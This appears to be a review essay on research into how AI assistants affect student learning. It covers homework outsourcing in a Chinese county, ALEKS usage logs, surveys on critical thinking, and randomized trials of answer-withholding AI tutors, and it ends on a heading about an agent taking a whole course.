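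Strömberg and colleagues explain how a school could miss a loss this large. They estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4 percent over the first two school years, and by 9.9 percent by June 2025, when many pupils had only just started using it. Most teachers also see a pupil in only one subject, where a 20 percent fall is not that rare even among pupils who don't use AI.

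### Homework outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues call the likely cause *homework outsourcing*, using AI to complete an assignment that a teacher set for practice. They could not see pupils' screens, so they inferred outsourcing from how long assignments took. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, so they counted an AI user who finished in less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and one who finished in less than 45 as outsourcing fully. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent met the first definition and 50 percent met the second.

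The scores fit this interpretation. The pupils who finished quickly did very well on homework, about as well as Chinese AI models do on similar questions, but very badly on exams. Pupils with better homework scores normally do better in exams too, but among AI users with above-average homework scores the relationship was reversed, and those with the highest homework scores did worst in exams.

The lost study time alone is too small to explain the fall in exam scores. Pupils saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, only 5 or 6 percent of the time they spent studying, yet their scores fell by 20 percent. Perhaps working through problems teaches much more per hour than sitting in class, as the Bjorks' research on generating answers would suggest. Pupils who use AI to do their weekend homework probably also use it for smaller tasks during the week, which the data on weekend assignments do not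 cover.

Some AI users kept spending 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. Their exam scores were similar to those of non-users who spent as long, but their homework scores were higher, so they were probably using AI on their homework. Their exam results had been about average before they started using AI, so they do not seem to have been unusually good pupils.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the AI users who kept their homework time. Benjamin Riley's essay *The 50 Percent Problem* quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do as well as other pupils or better once you control for study time. Riley replies that this control removes the study's main finding. He is right that it cannot show AI to be harmless, because AI probably does much of its harm by shortening homework. But the comparison suggests that using AI need not reduce what a pupil learns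 from an hour of homework. The pupils who kept their homework time may also have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI, so Strömberg and colleagues warn that making everyone else spend an hour on homework might not restore their learning.

When Riley asked how many AI users spent a long time on homework, Strömberg answered that only four of those who had used AI for more than five months ever took more than 65 minutes. Careful use of AI may have benefits, but very few of these teenagers used it to study longer.

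The essay's title overstates the problem, though. Of the pupils who used AI, 34 percent had fully outsourced their homework, and a fifth of all pupils did not use AI. Riley writes that half of all students had fully outsourced their homework, but that figure covers only pupils who had used AI for more than five months.

### Which pupils and subjects lost most

The losses in monthly exams, measured six to ten months after pupils started using AI, varied a good deal.

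| Comparison | Fall in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Subject | Social sciences 27%, science and mathematics 22%, English 17%, Chinese 9% |
| School level | Lower secondary 24%, upper secondary 17% |
| Sex | Boys 21.6%, girls 18.4% |
| Exam results before AI | Top third 24%, bottom third 16% |
| Reported AI use per week | Five hours or more 30%, up to one hour 5% |

Boys lost more, mainly because they used AI for more hours by their own account. High-school teachers told the researchers that older pupils have more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which may explain why they lost less. Strong pupils also lost more, perhaps because they had been learning more from their homework. At Middlebury College, by contrast, the stronger students gained most from AI.

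The subject results are harder to explain. Pupils reported using AI most in mathematics (66 percent) and English (55 percent), and only 30 to 40 percent reported using it in each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses were in social sciences such as politics and geography. If at most about half of the AI users had AI do their politics homework, and only those pupils learned less politics, their scores must have fallen by more than half to produce an average loss of 27 percent, which is hard to believe. Pupils may have underreported their use in these subjects, outsourcing in one subject may weaken study habits in the rest, or something besides AI homework may have lowered the scores.

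### How far to trust the estimates

The trends before adoption support comparing pupils who adopted AI with those who never did. In the ten months before the adopters started, the two groups' exam scores differed by only about 0.2 percent and moved together. The groups also had similar family backgrounds, though boys and pupils from better-off families were slightly more likely to adopt AI.

The adoption dates are less reliable because they depend on pupils' memories. Teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered for their AI apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, which did not happen. A date that was too early, such as the day a pupil installed an app they only began using later, would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than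 it did, but would not make a loss appear where there was none.

That is a good answer for most pupils, but the earliest dates look wrong. Some pupils said they had started in September or October 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular apps in the county, appeared in August 2023. By early 2023, the study shows a loss of about 25 percent for the earliest starters. Strömberg and colleagues say only that the tools available in September 2022 were more limited. Perhaps these pupils misremembered, or counted some other homework app as generative AI, but then it is unclear what lowered their scores so much within five months.

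This matters for two of the main results. The first is that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025. The researchers think pupils or teachers may have adapted, and they find a similar decline when they follow a fixed group of early users. But the pupils in that group said they had started in October 2022, so they add little support for the decline. The second is the full loss on the entrance exams, which comes from pupils who said they had started by June 2023, before Doubao existed.

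Another worry is that something else may have changed when pupils took up AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives an example from China. In parts of the country, many parents leave their children behind to work elsewhere, and those children's results fall sharply. If some of them turned to AI because their parents had left, the study's estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of the parents' absence. A pupil who loses interest in school might also stop studying and start copying at the same time.

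Strömberg and colleagues reply that large falls in scores almost never happened without AI. Only five pupils in the sample saw their average score fall by 20 percent over six months while not using it. Demombynes accepts that such shocks cannot explain the whole effect, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate. That seems right, since a shock too small to cause a 20 percent fall by itself could still account for part of one.

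The researchers also checked whether teachers had changed their exams as more pupils used AI. On county-wide exams, where pupils at different schools answer the same questions, the loss was about 23 percent, close to the main estimate. Pupils without AI also did not do noticeably worse in classes where more of their classmates used it.

The researchers could run fewer checks on the entrance exam results because each pupil takes each exam once, so there is no earlier score on the same exam. Their difference-in-differences estimates used monthly exam scores as the "before" measurement, and they could not test whether the trends were parallel. A separate analysis that adjusted for earlier results, including the Gaokao candidates' Zhongkao scores from June 2022, gave a somewhat smaller loss of about 5 percent on each exam. The Gaokao comparison is also more credible because the candidates who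 later used AI had done no better or worse than the others on that Zhongkao.

The 20 percent fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD). This is very large for education research, partly because the researchers first averaged each pupil's scores across seven to nine subjects. Pupils who do badly in one subject often do better in another, so these averages vary less than scores in any single subject. On the study's scale, the SD is about 15 points for the average and 26 for mathematics alone. The 20-point fall in the average is therefore 1.4 SD, while the 22-point fall in mathematics is 0.84 SD.

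Most other studies of education test one subject, so the 0.84 SD for mathematics is the better number to compare with them. Demombynes compares the 1.4 SD with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria, which makes the harm look more than four times as large as the benefit. With the mathematics figure, it is less than three times as large.

Strömberg and colleagues also describe their effect as similar in size to the 17 percent loss in the Turkish experiment. The percentages are similar, but the Turkish loss was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics. The Turkish result therefore does not confirm an effect as large as the Chinese one, although months of outsourcing could easily do more damage than one 90-minute session.

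The finding that AI lowered exam scores in this county is therefore more credible than the estimated size of the drop, 20 percent. The results are also surprisingly tidy for records of what teenagers did at home, with about four in five long-term AI users finishing their homework faster than almost any pupil without AI. A similar study in another county would now be more useful than further checks on this one.

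### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used activity logs instead of relying on students' memories. The logs covered 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The method was also a form of difference-in-differences, but it compared two kinds of problem instead of two groups of people.

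A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A chatbot is much less convenient for a graph problem, which requires her to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, they should therefore have sped up mainly on the word problems, whereas a loss of patience after the pandemic or a change to ALEKS's lessons should have affected both kinds of problem.

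The researchers estimated this equation:

Y(j, q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β × S(j) × T(q) + u(j, q)

Y is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in three-month quarter q. δ allows each topic to have its own usual level, since some are harder than others, and τ covers anything that changed for all topics in a given quarter. S is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T is 0 before the release of ChatGPT and then rises by one each quarter. β is how much the log time on word problems changed each quarter compared with graph problems, and u is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

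For college students, β was −0.0284. To convert a change in logarithms into a percentage, raise the number e (about 2.718) to that power:

- After one quarter, e^(−0.0284) ≈ 0.972, a fall of 2.8 percent.
- After 11 quarters, 11 × (−0.0284) = −0.3124, and e^(−0.3124) ≈ 0.73, a fall of about 27 percent.

The estimated fall in study time of 2.8 percent per quarter compounds to 27 percent by the end of the 11 quarters, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 34 percent. When the researchers assumed a single drop at the release of ChatGPT instead of a steady decline, they estimated a fall of 10 percent.

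Students' time on word problems fell by 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, since older students do more of their work unsupervised.

The trends before ChatGPT were not quite parallel, because college and high-school students were slowly taking longer on word problems relative to graph problems. If that drift would have continued without ChatGPT, the true fall for college students is larger, about 36 percent, but nobody can know whether it would have.

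Students might have worked faster because they had become better at word problems. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues used a related ALEKS test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it at home and others take it *proctored*, or under supervision. Over the 11 quarters, time on word problems fell by about 12 percent compared with graph problems in the unsupervised tests, but did not fall in the proctored tests. With millions of responses, the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 3 percent in either direction in the proctored tests. If students had become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

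The researchers then looked at whether students had learned less. After a first placement test, students can practise on ALEKS and retake the test. One question in 30 checks what they have retained, and ALEKS chooses it at random rather than based on the student's performance. Over the 11 quarters, the odds of answering these questions correctly in proctored tests fell by 25 percent for word problems compared with graph problems.

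FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a drop from about 80 to about 60 percent correct as a 25 percent reduction in the odds, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60 percent. If 80 percent of students answer correctly, the odds are 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by a quarter gives 3 to 1, which lowers the share of correct answers only to 75 percent.

The estimate is also very uncertain. Because the random questions are rare, it comes from only 6,698 answers, and the confidence interval runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds. When the researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random as a test, a result this large appeared in about 3 or 6 percent of cases, depending on how they shuffled. This is reasonable evidence of some loss, but its size remains largely unclear.

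The odds of a correct answer to the same kind of question rose by 85 percent in unsupervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues take this reversal as strong evidence for their explanation, since a worse curriculum or weaker students would have lowered scores in both settings. The reversal is strong evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that practising with AI lowered proctored scores, because students could cheat on a test at home whether or not they had practised honestly.

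The researchers acknowledge that they never observed AI use directly and could not follow individual students from practice to a later test. The practice-time data and the placement-test data come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though a company is unlikely to want evidence that people now learn less from its product.

The ALEKS study is most useful as a check on the Chinese study. It does not rely on students' reports of when they started using AI, and it also found that students spent less time on work AI could do and then did worse on that work when supervised.

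### What surveys can add

Logs and exam results do not show how students think about AI or whether their habits of mind are changing. Researchers can ask students about both in surveys, but it is hard to establish cause and effect from the answers.

The best-known example is Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), which surveyed 666 people of different ages and levels of education. Frequent users of AI tools tended to score lower on critical thinking. Gerlich argues that AI encourages cognitive offloading, which weakens critical thinking. But people who already dislike thinking hard may be more drawn to AI, and age or education could affect both AI use and critical thinking. A correlation in a single survey fits all of these explanations, and a statistical model that treats offloading as the link between AI use and critical thinking does not show which is right.

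Critics have also questioned how well such surveys measure critical thinking. *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a post from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises the blogger Pookins's critique of a widely cited paper, apparently Gerlich's. Pookins objects that the sample was unrepresentative, that the questions measured people's beliefs about their thinking rather than how well they thought, and that questions meant to measure different things overlapped. Answers to nearly identical questions are likely to be correlated. The post does not set out the evidence for its title's claim that the study appears to be AI-generated.

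PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) describes the measurements differently, reporting that Gerlich used performance-based tests as well as self-assessment. Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants about their dependence on AI. Even good tests of critical thinking would not show whether AI use came before weaker critical thinking. In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* fixed an error in one of the paper's tables.

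In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their coursework habits. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection on their own understanding, less need to understand why something works, and less critical thinking. Experience with AI did not seem to protect them. Students who liked technology, took risks and felt confident with computers were more affected, which surprised the researchers.

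Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a cycle in which routine use weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more use. Their survey results also fit a simpler explanation, that students who never cared much why a method works were the first to hand their work to AI. Surveying the same students every year, starting before they use AI heavily, would help separate the two. Testing their reasoning would also help, because a heavy AI user who reports reflecting less might think less carefully than before or might only have become more aware of how little she reflects.

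Surveys are no more reliable for measuring how much students use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe surveys in which high-school students reported about as much cheating after ChatGPT's release as before it. In other surveys, designed to make the admission less embarrassing, 20 to 34 percent of college students said they had used AI to cheat. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and different co-authors, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

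The Chinese study also relied on pupils to report their own AI use, so some of its "non-users" may have hidden theirs. If many had, the group's average homework time should have fallen as AI spread, but it stayed at 64 minutes.

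## AI tutors designed to withhold answers

A general-purpose app will do a homework assignment for any pupil who pastes it in, and many pupils in the Chinese county seem to have used one this way. An *AI tutor* often runs on the same kind of model, but its developers have set it up to coach learners with questions and hints, usually without giving the answer. That should at least make outsourcing harder. Whether it teaches anything is less clear, since the hint-giving version of GPT-4 in the Turkish experiment prevented a loss but brought no gain.

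Researchers reported several much larger trials in 2026. The results ranged from a clear gain to an apparent loss, and in some of the trials students hardly used the AI.

### How a coaching tutor works

Developers turn a model into a tutor mainly by giving it written instructions before the learner's first message. For a physics course at Harvard, the teaching team wrote instructions for each lesson to make the AI behave like an experienced instructor, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The Hechinger Report adds that the team told the tutor to encourage students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer. Greg Kestin, one of the physicists, also gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

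An AI tutor that has the worked solution can find the step where a student went wrong and ask about it, instead of only refusing to give the answer. Without the solution, the tutor must first solve the problem itself, and any mistake it makes may lead to a misleading hint.

A student working on the earlier fence problem, with 40 metres of fence and a wall as the fourth side, might write the area as x(40 − x), forgetting that two sides meet the wall. If she asks a general-purpose assistant for the answer and it replies with the correct formula, x(40 − 2x), and the full solution, she can copy the result without reading the explanation, however good, and never notice what was wrong with her formula.

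A coaching tutor would start by asking the student what she has tried. She types in her formula and says that the best x is 20, for an area of 400 square metres. The tutor compares this with its solution and asks how much fence her three sides would use. She adds 20, 20 and 20 and sees that she doesn't have 60 metres of fence. If she can't find the reason, the tutor gives a narrower hint by asking how many of the sides have length x. Once she has corrected the formula, she asks for the answer anyway. The tutor declines and suggests that she try 5, 10 and 15 for x. She gets areas of 150, 200 and 150, which give her a good idea of where the maximum is.

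In the second exchange she does all the algebra, but it takes much longer and she has many chances to give up. She can type "idk" until the hints become so narrow that the last one nearly gives the answer away. She can also paste the problem into another app.

Tutors differ in how strictly they withhold answers. The Harvard tutor eventually revealed them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy. Khanmigo replies with hints and questions about the pupil's current problem and does not supply answers. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested NUMI, a mathematics practice platform built for the experiment. NUMI's first hint is a question with two options, the right first step and a plausible mistake. After the pupil chooses, NUMI explains which is right and sends her back to the problem.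 The help button then disappears until she has attempted two more questions.

### Lessons built around a tutor

The Harvard course provides the most favourable result. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI tutor with a class in which students worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor. Students took one lesson each way, in random order, and learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, judging by a test straight afterwards. This is impressive because such classes are already a good way to teach science. But the experiment covered only two lessons at a very selective university, and the immediate test didn't measure whether the advantage lasted.

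*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. Students gained about as much from the AI tutor as from the human tutor.

These experiments suggest that AI models can tutor well once a student is talking to them, but they provide little evidence about whether students would choose to do so. Oreopoulos and Low make this point about the Harvard study and several others, in which the tutoring was already under way when the comparison began.

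Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that was closer to ordinary schooling. It tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app that tends to ask questions rather than give solutions, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, half the classrooms used Guided Learning and the others carried on as usual.

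The teachers had one day of training and then planned their own lessons. They were to use Gemini in two of the four weekly periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. In each of these lessons, the teacher introduced the objectives, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers also prepared opening prompts and questions for the pupils to use.

Pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher in mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the median to about the 60th percentile. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

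Google and Fab AI equate the gain from eight weeks with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so high mostly because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically learn little in a year, only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in the conversion used.

Pupils who started with higher scores gained more, with the benefit rising by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in starting score. Taken at face value, a pupil one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a pupil one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. The teachers mentioned gaps in literacy and computer skills, which might explain some of this difference, since a pupil who struggles to read will get little from a text conversation.

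Google developed Gemini and ran the trial with Fab AI, so it had an interest in the result, but the trial had some good safeguards. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests and scaled the scores without knowing which group each pupil was in.

Google's two figures on how often pupils sought answers from Gemini probably count different things. According to the trial report, pupils mainly wanted direct answers in 5 percent of conversations, weighted by volume. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google's announcement of the results, that solution-seeking questions fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. An average of 5 percent would be odd for a share that started at 25 percent and ended at 10.

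A bigger limitation is that the Gemini lessons differed from ordinary lessons in more than the use of AI. Pupils also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and discussed what they had done. No group followed the same lesson plan with a worksheet in place of Gemini, so the trial shows that the lessons as a whole worked but not how much the AI contributed. Google and Fab AI themselves describe the teachers' part as no less essential than Gemini's.

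### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found that, as of October 2025, it included no high-quality causal study of AI's effects on pupils in American schools. They thought tools that guide pupils through the steps looked more promising than general-purpose ones, but only 20 of the papers had strong causal evidence of any kind.

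Oreopoulos and Low have since reported a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily small-group remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available beside every problem. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software without AI tutoring.

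The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year. The gain was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The Tennessee gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 SD, about what earlier research on Khan Academy without AI implies. Eames and colleagues estimated 0.0047 SD per hour, or 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used their time best.

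None of the groups used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so this comparison relies on a different study with different pupils. The Tennessee estimate is also too imprecise to rule out some contribution from the tutor. But the records of pupils' activity make a large contribution unlikely.

In the second year, 96 percent of the pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but most used it little. Even when an exercise session included a wrong answer, the median pupil turned to the tutor just 17 percent of the time.

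About 39 percent of pupils' messages to Khanmigo were numbers or short phrases in reply to its questions, and another 24 percent were clicks on ready-made requests for help. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly "idk", demands for the answer, or requests for jokes and the like. Oreopoulos and Low point out that some of the tutor's questions may need only a short reply. Even so, pupils rarely explained their thinking or asked about something they did not understand.

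A pupil who gets a problem wrong can simply guess again. Using the AI tutor Khanmigo takes more effort, because she has to read a question, think about it and type a reply, and the benefit may not show until a test months later. The researchers paraphrased one pupil as wanting to be told the answer because there was no point in redoing a problem that was already wrong.

At home the temptation is stronger, because ChatGPT will finish the problem in seconds. Withholding answers is meant to protect learning, but it also gives students a reason to go elsewhere, and those who most want to avoid the work will probably leave first. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey brought no gain, and Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest this may be because pupils lost interest once they saw that it would not tell them the answer. The Tennessee records cover only what pupils did on Khan Academy, so they cannot confirm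 that explanation or show whether pupils turned to other apps.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after the page loaded, so the pupils studied in *One Click Away* no longer had to click to open it. The researchers found no detectable change in how often these pupils sent messages.

### Sal Khan's reading

Sal Khan, the founder and chief executive of Khan Academy, says his organisation had no part in designing or running the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he accepts that pupils used Khanmigo infrequently, which he attributes to their reluctance to ask for help and to a tutor that waited for them to ask. Khan Academy has since rebuilt the classroom version to make Khanmigo part of the practice, but the trial ended before the redesign reached schools.

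Khan prefers a figure of 0.14 SD for the overall effect. He argues that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit because they include pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. He also stresses that the comparison group was often using competing software. Both points are reasonable, since pupils who leave the sessions get no further practice from them, and it is harder to show a benefit over another program than over no program.

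Khan describes the 0.14 SD effect as the result for pupils who stayed in the programme for the whole second year, but the researchers calculated it from everyone assigned to the programme that year. They divided the effect on that whole group, 0.084 SD, by the share of the time those pupils were actually enrolled, about 61 percent. They deliberately avoided comparing only the pupils who stayed. Pupils leave when they improve, so if the programme works, that comparison would leave out pupils it had helped.

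This calculation assumes that the programme had no effect on pupils' scores after they left the sessions. If they kept some of what they had learned, 0.14 is too high, but Khan suggests that the true figure might be higher. The 0.14 SD estimate covers the whole programme, which was mostly ordinary practice, so it does not show that Khanmigo works.

### Giving pupils a reason to ask

If pupils ignore help because they can manage without it, one solution is to make it harder to manage without help. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried this with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district. The pupils used NUMI for one class period in March 2026 and took a four-question test about a week later.

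The researchers randomly gave half the pupils the AI tutor. The others used the same platform without AI, which showed them a worked solution whenever they made a mistake. Separately, half the pupils followed a *mastery rule*, which let them move to the next part only after answering three questions in a row correctly. The rest could move on more or less when they liked. Under the rule, getting an answer from the tutor helps only a little, because the pupil still has to solve the next question. Each pupil practised one of two topics but was tested on both, so the researchers could see what the practice had added.

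Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by almost 29 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference to test scores a week later. As in the Bjorks' research, pupils did better in practice without detectably learning more. Some of the extra pupils who reached three in a row may have done so by repetition or lucky guessing.

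The AI tutor slowed pupils down, and they completed fewer questions. But after a mistake they were more likely to get the next question right, particularly under the mastery rule. Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with the AI tutor also did about 3 percentage points better on the delayed test question that matched their first exercise. They did no better on the corresponding question from the topic they had not practised, which suggests the gain came from the practice.

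Three points is a small difference, and the result is only marginally significant. It is also the most favourable of several comparisons, though there were good reasons to focus on it because nearly everyone reached the first exercise and many never reached the second. By comparison, practising the topic with neither AI nor the rule improved performance on that question by about 4 points. A tutor that nearly doubled the benefit of a single class period would be well worth having, but another trial would be needed to show that this one did.

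Another approach is to start the conversation for the pupil. In a trial by Google and the education company Eedi in five British secondary schools, a chat opened whenever a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding. A human tutor checked the AI's replies before sending them, as the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describe. These pupils did at least as well as those whose tutor worked without AI. Human checking gives up some of the savings that make AI tutoring attractive.

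### An assistant that few students opened

A study of undergraduates at the University of Maryland had a much worse result. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the fraction experiments, covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly gave some in each group access to the university's own AI assistant for their students. Fifteen of the 30 instructors got access, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

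The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to it, and recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades across all courses were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

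The assistant is unlikely to have caused losses this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it for a single session. If use was about as common in the sections behind the 0.37 SD estimate, and the assistant harmed only the students who used it, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average. That would take a middling student to the bottom 1 percent of the class, which is too much harm to attribute to asking a chatbot a few questions.

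If the effect is real, it must have reached students who never opened the assistant. Perhaps some took an official AI tool as permission to use ChatGPT, or some instructors put less work into their course pages. The result could also be due to chance, since with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could shift the average. Participation also depends on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets up.

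The trial is a poor test of coaching tutors. Instructors could choose between a mode that answered directly, which was the default, and a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

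Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The university has put off a wider release. The delay seems sensible because most students ignored the tool, whatever its effect on their grades.

### How much depends on the teacher

One explanation for the different results is that students learn from AI tutors when a teacher supervises them. The trials partly support this, but supervision can take forms that differ in important ways.

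| Trial | What prompted students to use the AI | How much they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | It was the lesson | One whole lesson | About twice the gain of a class |
| Sierra Leone | The teacher assigned it in half of lessons | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | +0.258 SD |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Pupils chose, in supervised sessions | In 17% of sessions with a mistake (median pupil) | +0.06 to 0.08 SD, probably mostly from practice |
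| Tennessee, NUMI | The platform offered help after mistakes | One class period | About +3 points on one question, with the mastery rule |
| Maryland | Students chose | 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

The Tennessee pupils who ignored Khanmigo had a teacher or specialist in the room, a small group and a fixed time to practise. This supervision got them to do the exercises but not to talk to the tutor. In Sierra Leone, the teacher made the conversation with Gemini the task, gave pupils a question to start with and asked about the conversation afterwards. A pupil who ignored Gemini would have had little to do for much of the lesson.

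Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, found that encouragement from an adult did little to increase pupils' use of an AI reading tutor. They randomly assigned American elementary school children to use the tutor alone or with a person there to motivate them. Nearly half of those working alone never used it, even though they had time set aside. The goal was two half-hour sessions a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. The helpers added between one and four minutes of use a week, and reading scores did not improve.

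Assigning specific problems may get more pupils to use an AI tutor. In Arizona, teachers chose which problems pupils should do on Goblins, a practice website with an AI tutor that can speak. Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, far more than the 5 percent or so who typically use educational software as intended. They scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, though they may have been keener on mathematics. Two problems a week is also a low target, and only 6 percent of pupils spent half an hour a week on the site.

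The trials also compared AI with different things, so teachers cannot fully explain the difference in results. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the comparison was with an ordinary lesson. In Tennessee, it was with small-group teaching that often included other practice software. Even a tutor that worked equally well in both places would probably have produced a larger measured gain in Sierra Leone.

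The best evidence that instructors matter comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They asked instructors to design AI activities for their own courses, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and data analysis, and helped them build the activities. Some instructors made coaching agents that asked questions, while others made practice tutors or simulated business meetings. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

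The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the activities at once or at least a term later, and compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years. On supervised exams without AI, students in the classes that started at once gained between 0.26 and 0.32 SD, depending on the method of analysis. These results contrast sharply with those of the Maryland trial, even though both trials lasted at least a full term and tested undergraduates in ordinary courses.

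However, these instructors had volunteered and already had an idea they wanted to try. Someone who spends weeks building a tool may also teach the rest of the course with more care. No group of instructors received a ready-made tutor, so the trial cannot show that designing the tool was what mattered, although Li and colleagues emphasise that explanation. Use was uneven here too. One instructor said that some students used the AI a lot and the rest only once.

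Guidance can change how students use an existing assistant. In a field experiment at a university that already had a course assistant, Gallegos gave students guidance on using it to learn for the final exam. Their conversations became more like tutoring, and their exam scores rose by 0.21 SD. This experiment tests guidance more directly than any comparison between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, and it suggests that some students who ask only for answers will use an assistant to learn if a teacher shows them how.

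## Assessing students when AI can do the assignment

Even when students learn well with an assistant, their teacher still has to find out what each of them can do and give a grade. A good mark for the fence problem is a claim that the student can solve problems like it, although all the teacher has seen is a page. *Validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports such a claim. To get from the page to the student, a teacher has to assume three things:

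1. The student did the work.
2. Doing it takes the ability the teacher wants to measure.
3. The student could do it again on a similar problem.

AI mainly undermines the assumption that the student did the work, because using a chatbot is quicker and cheaper than asking a classmate or paying an essay writer.

AI has also shown that some assignments never measured what teachers thought they did. Around 2021, Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University tried GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, on the quizzes on his course's assigned reading. Kästner (2026) recalls in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* that its answers met his marking criteria although it had never seen the assigned paper. A well-informed student could presumably also have passed without reading it.

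*Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Cornell University study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. In the study, 37 percent said they used generative AI at least monthly, and 9 percent said they had used it to cheat. Cheating is probably more common than that, since students often hide their AI use. But even 9 percent is a problem for students who don't cheat, because an employer reading a transcript cannot tell which grades to believe.

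### An agent that took a whole course

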